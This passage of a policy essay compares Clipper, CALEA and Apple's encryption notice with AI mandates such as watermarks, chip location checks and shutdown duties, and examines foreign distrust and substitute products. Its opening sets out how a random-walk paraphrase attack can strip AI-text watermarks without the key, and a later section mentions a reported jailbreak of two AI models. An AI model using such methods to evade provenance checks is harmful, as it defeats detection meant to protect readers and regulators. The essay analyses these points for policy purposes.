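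The attack in the proof is a random walk. The attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps it only if the quality holds up, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all the good responses and no longer depends on where the walk started. The attacker has made every decision without the key, so the final text should match the key's pattern about as often as unmarked text would. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text will therefore rarely flag this text. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermarking scheme the developer used.

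The result covers even watermarks that nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can test only existing ones. It also becomes more worrying as AI improves, because better models are better at judging quality and making small changes. The second assumption, that an attacker can move between good answers in small steps, is easier to doubt. This may be impossible when a request has only a few good answers, as with a short program that must run correctly, though such outputs also have little room for a watermark.

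The proof also does not rule out useful watermarks that are less than strong. The walk can take hundreds of steps, and a watermark that survives cropping, compression and light editing may be enough for a platform.

### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require hidden marks on AI output:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, revised on 30 September | 1 September 2025 |
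| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Machine-readable marking | Disclosure naming the provider, system and time, with a unique identifier | Metadata naming the provider, with a content number. Watermarks are encouraged |
| Removal | Marking must be robust as far as is technically feasible | Disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label |

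The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains that a later regulation gave providers of existing systems the extra four months, which have just ended. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) contains the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Companies that don't sign have to convince regulators that their own methods are adequate.

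The code asks for two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, on most images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens, which is roughly 150 words according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Signatories must make their marking and detection, taken together, withstand paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and scanning, as far as feasible. They must also assess how well the marking and detection resist deliberate removal and copying, and must not sell or promote removal tools. Their terms of use have to forbid tampering with metadata, but the developer of an open-source model only has to tell users that leaving the metadata intact is good practice.

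Signatories must also provide free detectors. For plain text, they may restrict these to verified experts, including police, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable. Ball objects that people are supposed to get clear information under the law, but most of them can't use the detectors that would provide it. However, the restriction could make watermarks harder to evade. Blaze could forge a LEAF because he could check each guess on his card, and someone editing a watermarked essay could use an open detector in the same way. The European Commission's code encourages limits on how often people can query a detector, which would slow this kind of testing without excluding the public.

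California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but the National Law Review reports that legislators delayed it to match the European date. An amendment, SB 1000, then took effect immediately on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the amendment removed an exemption for systems with up to a million monthly users, so small developers now have to comply. A developer that knows a licensee has disabled the marking has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

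SB 1000's standard of "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is hard to reconcile with the evidence, and the European wording is more realistic. A screenshot removes metadata, and *Watermarks in the Sand* gives a general reason to doubt that any watermark is permanent. The law requires developers to embed the disclosure only as far as is technically feasible, and a court might apply the same limit to the durability standard.

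China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content go furthest in regulating users. They forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. They also require visible labels in many cases, though a user can ask for a copy without one. The user must then accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. Such a ban lets prosecutors charge people who remove labels, but it does not make removal easier to detect.

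### When partial compliance is enough

A wiretap is usually aimed at a few suspects. If they evade it, the police get nothing, even if everyone else leaves their LEAFs intact. Location checks on AI chips have the same problem, since only smugglers need to fake a location. A watermark, by contrast, covers millions of texts and images, and for some purposes it is enough that most people leave it in place.

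One such purpose is keeping AI output out of the data that developers use to train new models. A filter that catches 90% of marked text removes most of the problem, and hardly anyone has a reason to evade it. Researchers estimating how much of the web is AI-generated can also tolerate missing marks if they know roughly how many are missing. Platforms can label pictures that people share for fun, which may be most of the AI images their users see.

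Watermarks are far less use against fraud, fake evidence or a forged video of a candidate just before an election. The people behind these have a strong motive to strip the mark or use a generator that never adds one. They may even benefit from watermarking, because it gives viewers a reason to trust images without a label. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 images, of which 400 are AI-generated, and 95% of those keep their watermarks. The platform labels 380 images, so only 20 of the 620 without a label, about 3%, come from AI. A viewer can then reasonably assume that an unlabelled image is almost certainly real, but if the missing watermarks are mostly the work of people who want to deceive, this assumption is least reliable for the images that could do the most harm.

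Cheating at school falls in between. A student who uses AI to save time may not want to reword a third of an essay, so a watermark could catch many such students, at least until a free program does the rewording. The university would still need a high threshold to avoid accusing honest students, and a detector for every model a student might have used. The European Commission's code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

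## Why Clipper failed and CALEA lasted

Hardly anyone bought Clipper, so there was little need to evade it. CALEA became law 18 months after the Clipper announcement, under the same president, and phone companies still have to comply with it. The main difference was that Clipper depended on customers choosing it, while CALEA put a duty on phone companies, whose customers had no say.

### A phone that only the government bought

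Clipper was voluntary, but the White House planned to encourage its adoption. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history by supporters of strong encryption, explain that the government promised to buy a huge number of Clipper devices in the hope that the rest of the market would follow. A February 1993 briefing, published by the privacy group EPIC, describes the first order. AT&T would make 9,000 secure telephones for the government at about $1,000 each, about half what the FBI's existing secure phones cost. The $9 million total would probably come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

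Blaze recalls in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the phone's only major customer, and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. If it bought all 9,000, fewer than 4,500 were opened in that time. He blames the weak sales on both the escrow and the price. The chip came from a single supplier, so no competition brought the price down.

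Public reaction was overwhelmingly negative. When NIST asked for comments in 1993, only two of the 320 it received were positive. A trade association of 26 large computer companies criticised the plan, even though one member, AT&T, was making the phone. Over 50,000 people signed an online petition against it, and in a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans were opposed. Most of those polled probably knew little about key escrow, but a voluntary product, unlike a law, needs willing buyers.

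The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. By January 1995 AT&T was working with a chipmaker on a much stronger encryption chip, and an analyst told the *Wall Street Journal* that Clipper was "dead".

### Why the government gave up on escrow

It seems doubtful that Blaze's forged LEAF was the "final death blow" to Clipper, as Kehl and colleagues call it. The forgery embarrassed the government, but a flaw that let customers escape escrow gave them little reason to reject the phone. The escrow policy also continued for about three years after the discovery.

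For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people from government, industry and advocacy groups in 2021 to find out what ended the policy. Most gave the greatest weight to the industry's argument that foreign customers would refuse escrowed products and buy from other countries. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". None of the 11 named Blaze's attack as the decisive cause.

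The interviews are better evidence that officials believed the argument than that it was true. The interviewees were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and some had reputations to defend. Richard George, the former NSA official who told Landau about flaws in CALEA switches, disagreed with the majority and credited court rulings and public anger over privacy. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, thought that nobody had examined the industry's claim very closely, and that escrow might have been commercially acceptable if each country had held its own keys. But he also said that "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

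Companies can sign up to a scheme without adopting it, as happened with key recovery. In October 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into later products. It would renew the licences every six months only for companies making progress. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the technology, and membership grew to more than 50. Yet in September 1997 Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA was a founding member, publicly compared key recovery to giving the government the keys to people's lives.

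Jarvis and Martin date the end of escrow to around late 1997, and Abelson and colleagues date it to 2000. The two dates are compatible if officials lost faith in the policy well before they finished dismantling the export controls that supported it.

### How CALEA took hold

CALEA had an easier start because the FBI, under pressure from privacy advocates, had accepted the exemption for customers' own encryption. Congress also authorised $500 million, about 55 times the cost of the planned Clipper order, to help carriers modify their existing equipment.

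Even so, CALEA nearly stalled. Three audits by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, all titled *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004, 2006 and 2008), describe the delays. By March 1998, more than three years after the law passed, no carrier had modified any equipment under it and the FBI had paid them nothing.

The first dispute was over what a wiretap had to include. In December 1997 the industry published a technical standard that left out nine capabilities the Justice Department wanted. One was the ability to keep listening to people a suspect had put on hold during a conference call. Another was a record of any digits the suspect dialled after the call connected. In 1999 the FCC ordered carriers to provide six of the nine. An appeals court sent four of those back for reconsideration in 2000, and the FCC reaffirmed all six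 in 2002. The main deadline moved from October 1998 to June 2000, and the deadline for the six extra capabilities became June 2002.

Carriers could ask for more time, and simply filing a request gave them a provisional extension of up to two years. According to the 2006 audit, about 1,400 carriers with 10,784 switches sought extensions in 2000. By 2004 the number had fallen to about 400 carriers with 1,287 switches. The FBI assumed that carriers that had stopped asking had complied. The auditors were not convinced, partly because the 400 were not necessarily among the original 1,400.

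Money caused the other long dispute. The Act treated equipment installed before 1995 as compliant unless the government paid to upgrade it, so carriers had every reason to wait. Cost estimates from just three of them added up to more than the entire fund. The FBI decided to buy the wiretap software from the switch manufacturers and let carriers have it free. The 2008 audit shows where the money went:

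| Use of the fund, 1997–2007 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Software licences from manufacturers | $451.7 million |
| Payments to carriers to install, activate and test the software | $7.5 million |
| Money that Congress took back in 2007 | $40.3 million |
| Left in the fund | $5,037 |

The auditors could not judge whether the software was worth the price, because the manufacturers would not provide adequate cost data. Police could not use the software until carriers activated it. In 2006 the FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10% to 20% of landline switches, compared with about half of mobile switches from before 1995 and 90% of newer ones.

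Five landline carriers gave the auditors much better figures for their own networks. All 1,285 of their newer switches and 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones complied, or 54% overall. Three mobile carriers reported full compliance. These were the companies' own figures, and nobody knew the national compliance rate because the law did not require carriers to report it. The FCC did not have a complete list of carriers, since the states license them.

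It is still fairly clear that carriers complied when they bought new equipment, which they generally had to pay for themselves, and held out on old equipment in the hope of reimbursement. Congress took back the remaining money, which ended the FBI's plans to pay more landline carriers. But by 2002 more than three-quarters of wiretaps were on mobile phones and other portable devices, so the older landline switches mattered less and less.

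### Apple's third option

In Britain, Apple responded to an access order by removing a feature. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which orders it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In early 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice covering encrypted data in iCloud, its online storage service.

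Apple normally holds the keys to customers' iCloud backups, so it can decrypt them when it receives a lawful request. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple can't read the backups. MacRumors' *Apple's Data Encryption Changes in the UK Explained* (2025) reports that new users in the UK lost this option on 21 February 2025. Apple said the change affected ten types of data, including backups, photos and notes, but not iMessage or FaceTime. It also said it had never built a back door and never would.

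Apple cannot turn the feature off remotely for existing users. They will have to turn it off themselves to keep using their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not yet set a deadline, according to a MacRumors report of 19 November 2026 cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

Apple challenged the British government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, apparently covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

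On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the government's argument that merely confirming that the notice exists would damage national security. The notice's contents remain secret, and the judges have not yet ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the Act allows the government to regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes disproportionately with human rights. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

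Martin thinks Apple has in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for new British users, since Apple can again decrypt their backups without building anything new. The withdrawal would not satisfy an order that also covered people abroad or existing users of the feature. Abelson and colleagues predicted that companies would leave countries with access rules, but Apple gave up one optional feature and kept selling iPhones. A phone company could not avoid CALEA this way, because it could hardly stop carrying calls.

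### Conditions for a mandate to take hold

These cases suggest five conditions that help a mandate succeed:

- Few firms have to do the technical work. CALEA covered well over a thousand carriers, but the FBI could get most of the software from five major manufacturers.
- The duty is real. Carriers could delay CALEA for years but could not decline it, whereas anyone could decline Clipper.
- The cost is low, or someone else pays it.
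- Customers have no easy substitute. A caller could buy a different secure phone, but every American carrier was subject to CALEA.
- Users barely notice. Clipper was a $1,000 box with a button to press, while CALEA's wiretap functions were out of sight in the network.

Three cases are too few to show which conditions are essential. Funding looks the least important, since carriers complied on new equipment without much funding, and the promise of money gave them a reason to delay on old equipment. Apple's case suggests a sixth condition, that the firm cannot carry on its business without the affected product.

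The AI mechanisms meet the five conditions to very different degrees:

| Mechanism | Few firms? | Real duty? | Low or funded cost? | No easy substitute? | Barely noticeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | Yes | Proposed, but audits might do instead | Yes | Depends on rival chips | Yes, for honest owners with good connections |
| Chip off-switch | Yes | No | Firmware perhaps, new circuits no | Partly, since older chips have no switch | No, owners must keep renewing licences |
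| Shutdown duty | Yes | Proposed, with large fines | Yes | Partly, since users can run published models | Yes, until someone uses it |
| Government evaluators | Yes | Proposed | Partly, since the government supplies staff | Yes, for the companies covered | Yes, unless they delay a release |
| Watermark on hosted models | Partly | Yes, in the EU, California and China | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watermark on open models | No | Yes, but hard to enforce | Yes | No | Yes |

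Like the firms that made CALEA workable, chip designers and the largest AI developers are few, easy to find and too heavily invested to leave. A shutdown duty on hosted models probably has the best prospects, because developers already control the servers and most customers would never notice. The prospects for ping checks are nearly as good. An off-switch requirement would also fall on firms of this kind, but it would be much more expensive and noticeable, and chip buyers would have a strong reason to object.

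Any of these firms could still copy Apple. A developer might withhold its best model from a country with a strict shutdown law, and a chipmaker might design a slightly weaker chip that falls outside the rules.

The makers of open image and text generators are more like the software publishers of the 1990s. There are many of them, some are tiny, and people can copy their products without permission. Someone running an open image model at home can delete the step that adds the watermark and share the altered version. A government can fine the original publisher, but it has no equivalent of a switch manufacturer through which to reach every copy.

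### Adoption and merit

CALEA's survival shows that a government could impose it, but later intrusions into wiretap systems showed that it was not safe. Its survival also doesn't show how much police needed it. When the inspector general's staff asked which wiretaps had failed because of the delays, the FBI could not tell them. The FBI said that police had complained at meetings of a technical forum, but the auditors read the minutes and found no significant mention of such problems. Courts authorised 1,058 wiretaps in 1995 and 1,359 in 2002, even though most landline switches still lacked active CALEA software. However, the 2004 audit notes that police did not have to report wiretaps they could not carry out, so some harm may have gone unrecorded.

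Hardly anyone used Clipper enough to reveal whether its cipher was weak or whether its escrow agents would have abused their keys, so its commercial failure does not prove either.

A mechanism that users don't notice is easier to mandate because they won't complain about it, but it is also more dangerous because they won't notice its faults. In Athens, intruders exploited wiretap software that Vodafone's staff had little reason to watch. CALEA's auditors found that even the agencies in charge did not know who had complied. A shutdown duty or a ping check could attract just as little attention once in place. Congress could avoid that by requiring companies to report whether their mechanisms work and to let outsiders test them.

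## Foreign distrust of technology with government features

The fourth premise of the exceptional access critique is that mandates erode trust and drive away law-abiding customers. Foreign customers have more reason than Americans to worry about a mechanism that the US government can use, even one they would barely notice day to day, because they can do less about misuse. Suspicion alone can drive them away, since a ministry or a bank can't easily inspect a chip and would suffer badly if the suspicion were correct.

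The 1990s offer little direct evidence that foreign buyers distrust technology with government features. Industry's warning that foreigners would refuse escrowed products helped end the key escrow policy, but hardly anyone had tried to sell such products abroad. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that American technology companies lost business because of Clipper while European and Asian rivals advertised their independence from it. It gives no figures for these losses.

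### What the Snowden leaks cost

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained foreigners' data from American internet companies. Foreign customers learned that the US government could access data they had entrusted to an American firm.

Two months later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming they lost 10% to 20% of the foreign market. Its main evidence was an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 56% said they were less likely to use one. The research firm Forrester suggested that the total could reach $180 billion if it included other kinds of hosting and outsourcing, and losses by providers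 in other countries.

A survey taken weeks after the leaks is a poor guide to what people would buy over the next three years. In 2015 Forrester cut its figure to $47 billion, while ITIF said the real cost would probably be far more than $35 billion. Neither measured lost sales directly. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. That rules out a collapse but doesn't refute the forecasts, which were about how much faster American companies would have grown without the leaks.

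Cisco, which makes network equipment, said in November 2013 that its orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia from a year earlier. Its executives acknowledged that the leaks had made some Chinese customers hesitate, but they mostly blamed weak emerging economies. The Chinese central government's approved purchasing list included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Chinese suppliers gained places on the list over the same period, so the government may have been trying to help domestic companies as well as protect its secrets.

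In the most famous lost sale, Brazil chose 36 Gripen fighters from Saab of Sweden over Boeing's F/A-18 in December 2013, a deal then valued at $4.5 billion. Snowden's documents had shown that the NSA spied on President Dilma Rousseff, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the affair had ruined Boeing's chances. The government said it chose the Gripen, the cheapest of the three finalists, for its performance, its cost and Saab's willingness to share technology. Nobody can say how much distrust contributed to Boeing's loss of the contract.

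Germany's decision to drop Verizon is easier to interpret because the government explained it publicly. In June 2014 the interior ministry said it would end the company's contract for government networks, citing the links between intelligence agencies and firms that the leaks had exposed. But this was one government protecting its own communications, and most businesses and consumers did nothing as drastic.

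CSIS cites the F-35 fighter jet as a modern parallel. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or abandoned purchases, partly because they worried that the United States could control the aircraft through its software. Rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced them, so the F-35 case, like Brazil's purchase of Gripens, doesn't show how much distrust alone mattered.

### China and the H20

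The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia designed for China, weak enough to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. Between those decisions, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which at that stage would have required exported chips to verify their location.

Chinese officials warned about foreign chips before they confronted Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that on 21 July the Ministry of State Security said some foreign chips might contain deliberate back doors and suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems. Later that month, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

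On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's alleged security risks. The regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' demands for tracking and said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Its statement identified no specific flaw in the H20.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that Nvidia denied its chips had back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The following week, the company published a longer denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In it, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip and warned that mandatory kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Nvidia had to convince Beijing that its chips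 had no kill switches while also persuading Washington not to require them.

Such a denial can be true and still fail to reassure a buyer, because a firmware update might add an off-switch later if American law required one. The bill in Congress therefore gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry even if the H20 had no off-switch at the time.

Within weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using Nvidia's H20 chip, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Gulf Times' *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025), a Bloomberg report. The notices did not ban the chip. In some of them, authorities asked companies why they bought the H20 when Chinese chips were available, and whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware.

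In September the same regulator also told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The order came days after Beijing found that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law (Gordon, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, 2025).

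### From the H20 to the H200

In January 2026 Washington began considering licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip, case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing then became the main obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

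Nvidia's first deliveries of H200 chips to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July. The company told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China in the next quarter, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). It went on to sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the shipments had stopped. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

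By then about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Chinese companies themselves seem to want the chips badly. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in late October a mainland seller asked roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s, though nobody confirmed a sale. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research had acquired the restricted chip. Chinese military researchers have more to fear from an American off-switch than most buyers do, so they either didn't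 believe one existed or thought the chip was worth the risk.

### Distrust or industrial policy

People who spoke to Bloomberg for the August 2025 report said Beijing feared tracking and remote shutdown, and also wanted companies to move to Chinese chips. The second motive predated the Chip Security Act. By September 2024, eight months before the bill, officials had urged companies to choose domestic chips over the H20. They had also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet.

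National pride may have added a third motive. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a *Financial Times* report that three Chinese agencies pushed domestic chips harder after finding remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick "insulting". Lutnick had said the United States wanted to keep China using its fourth-best AI chip.

Security fears explain some of the details better than industrial policy does. The guidance was strictest for government work, and China had earlier kept Tesla cars and iPhones out of some sensitive places. In 2023 it barred the American memory-chip maker Micron from critical infrastructure after a security review. Geopolitechs reports that companies not covered by the ban became wary of Micron too, although no American law required a back door in its products.

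Beijing's treatment of the H200 looks more like industrial policy. If Americans could switch the chip off remotely, a Chinese company's H200s would be as vulnerable abroad as in China, yet Beijing let companies keep most of their permitted H200s abroad. It may have worried more about sensitive data at home, but the arrangement also left the mainland market to Chinese chipmakers.

Industrial policy probably explains most of Nvidia's lost sales in China, and the American bill mainly gave Beijing a convenient argument. That argument can still do harm. CSIS expects Beijing to present even limited tracking as American overreach, which would justify its own investment in chips and encourage non-aligned countries to question how neutral American suppliers are. A government with no chip industry to protect might find the argument persuasive even if China makes it for selfish reasons.

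### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Inquirer's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* reports that the company said it had no practical way to block only foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

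The government did not tell Anthropic exactly what the danger was. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites press reports that some of the officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Commerce lifted the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them.

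No law had required Anthropic to build a shutdown mechanism. The department used its export-control powers, which the German broadcaster DW notes had mainly covered chips and other hardware until then. Anthropic could comply because it ran the models on servers it controlled. Foreign customers of a hosted American model were therefore exposed to a shutdown even without an exceptional access mandate. A formal shutdown duty might add less to their distrust than critics expect, though it would make the risk harder to forget.

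The reaction in Europe was quick. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the suspension a clear case of a kill switch and said it disproved claims that Washington would never cut off digital services. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off foreign users was becoming normal and urged European governments to treat their digital dependence as a priority. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, the European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory" and called for stronger technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers.

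IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the kill-switch label and treats the affair as a security problem that needed better governance. IAPP is probably right that the US government was not trying to pressure Europe. But the order singled out foreigners, and whatever the motive, a company in Lyon that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the service.

The suspension strengthened existing plans. The EU had presented a new package on technological sovereignty only days earlier (Szczepanski, 2026, *Fable 5*). Researchers quoted by The Decoder agreed that the suspension was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. Some wanted a huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

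None of this measures lost sales. DW suggested at the time that the order could hurt Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The company went public in November and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The immediate alarm was again a poor guide to what followed, although the valuation reflects the whole business and Anthropic could still have lost many European customers.

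### Whether verification could open markets

Supporters of location checks can argue that verification would increase exports. The US government refuses some chip sales because it can't tell where the chips will end up. If a buyer in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could show that its chips had not been moved, officials would have less reason to refuse. CSIS, though sceptical of a mandate, recommends a voluntary version in which companies that agree to verification get American technology on easier terms. It also calls for NIST to lead an independent review of the technology with industry and allied countries, partly so that others will trust the result.

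The argument is plausible, but a check that increases Washington's trust in the buyer could also reduce the buyer's trust in Washington, which is the critique's concern. Suppose American chipmakers sell $10 billion of chips a year to countries with few restrictions. If verification persuades officials to allow another $2 billion of sales elsewhere, losing 20% of existing sales because of it would cancel the gain. If it leads them to allow only $200 million more, a 2% loss would be enough.

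The benefit therefore depends on whether officials relax the rules. The 2025 bill would have let the Commerce Department recommend changes to export rules based on how well companies complied, which is much weaker than a promise to relax them. U.S. permission is also not always enough. The government licensed H200 sales to China without a location mandate, and most of the chips still got no further than Hong Kong.

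If Anthropic had verified its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans during the June suspension, but European customers would still have lost access. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might even have made things worse for European customers, because a government might be more willing to cut off foreigners if it could do so without also hurting American businesses.

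### Evidence that would separate the two effects

Total sales would be a very poor measure of how many customers refuse chips over location checks while chips are scarce. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that the company would grow much faster without its constraints, according to Stan. If one customer refuses a chip because of a location check, Nvidia can sell it to the next customer in the queue with no change in revenue.

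Records of individual orders would be more useful. To measure lost trust, researchers could count the buyers who turned down chips they could legally buy and gave the check as their reason. To measure wider access, they could count the applications that the Commerce Department first rejected, then approved once the same buyer accepted verification.

Nvidia's new rule that specialist AI cloud companies abroad must run its location-checking software could provide an early test, if researchers compared those companies' orders with the orders of similar companies the rule does not cover. If orders from the covered companies grew by 4% and the others' by 10%, the difference of six percentage points would be a rough estimate of how much the rule had reduced growth in orders. That estimate would include the effect of companies put off by the software's cost or inconvenience rather than by distrust.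 It also would not measure the effect of an off-switch, which buyers would have far more reason to fear.

China is a bad place to run this comparison because its government has domestic chipmakers to promote. Malaysia would be better because it has no comparable industry, so a Malaysian company that rejected an American chip would more likely be objecting to the chip or the government behind it. Researchers should look at signed contracts and cancelled orders rather than what customers say they might do, which is what the 2013 forecasts relied on.

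## Substitutes that lack the required mechanism

The other half of the critique's fourth premise is that a mandate binds only the products within a government's reach. The users who object most can switch to other products, so those who stay are mostly people the government was never worried about. For example, a Malaysian company loses little by turning down an American AI chip with a location check if another supplier sells an equally good chip without one.

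Switching to a product that never had the required mechanism is simpler than defeating the mechanism by forging a LEAF or stripping a watermark.

### Counting encryption products

Two surveys, 17 years apart, counted encryption products beyond the reach of American law. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. They posted requests to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed export controls on encryption, partly funded the survey.

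There were fewer good substitutes than the total suggests. The researchers identified at least 167 products that used strong ciphers with long keys, but many others still offered DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key. The researchers had obtained several of the foreign products over the years and judged them, on average, about as good as American ones.

The survey also describes a case in which customers did switch. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote. But the banks were avoiding short keys rather than escrow, and most of the foreign advertising in the survey appealed to the same concern. Only two of the eight companies it quotes mention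 government access. Cybernetica of Estonia promised "no backdoors", and Utimaco of Germany guaranteed that no escrow rule could weaken its products.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when the FBI was again asking for access. They found 865 products, of which 304 were American, 546 were foreign and the rest were of unidentified origin. About 44% of the foreign products were free. The foreign products included 104 programs for encrypting messages and 35 for voice calls, so someone avoiding an American mandate had many alternatives.

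Development could also move to another country. Silent Circle, which sold secure communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it that year, others continued developing its code in France, Germany and Tanzania. If a government forced one developer to add an access feature, developers in another country might soon offer a copy of the product without it.

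Schneier and colleagues conclude that a mandate would mostly affect people who don't care enough about surveillance to switch products, and would catch only criminals too careless or lazy to switch. Their count is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. About 600 of the products came from an appeal to readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and the researchers judged quality from marketing material. They counted products, not users, so a code library for hobbyists' circuit boards counts as much as a popular messaging app. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete, but this strengthens their case, since any missing products would be further substitutes.

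An alternative can be available without being widely used. Strong foreign encryption was common in 1999, yet American police hardly ever encountered encryption in their 2010 wiretaps. An access mandate might have given more suspects a reason to use foreign encryption, but a messaging app is useful only if the other person has it too. Schneier and colleagues reply that a criminal can use a foreign app with accomplices and an American one with everyone else. That seems right for an organised group, which can tell its members what to install.

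### How much a mandate loses

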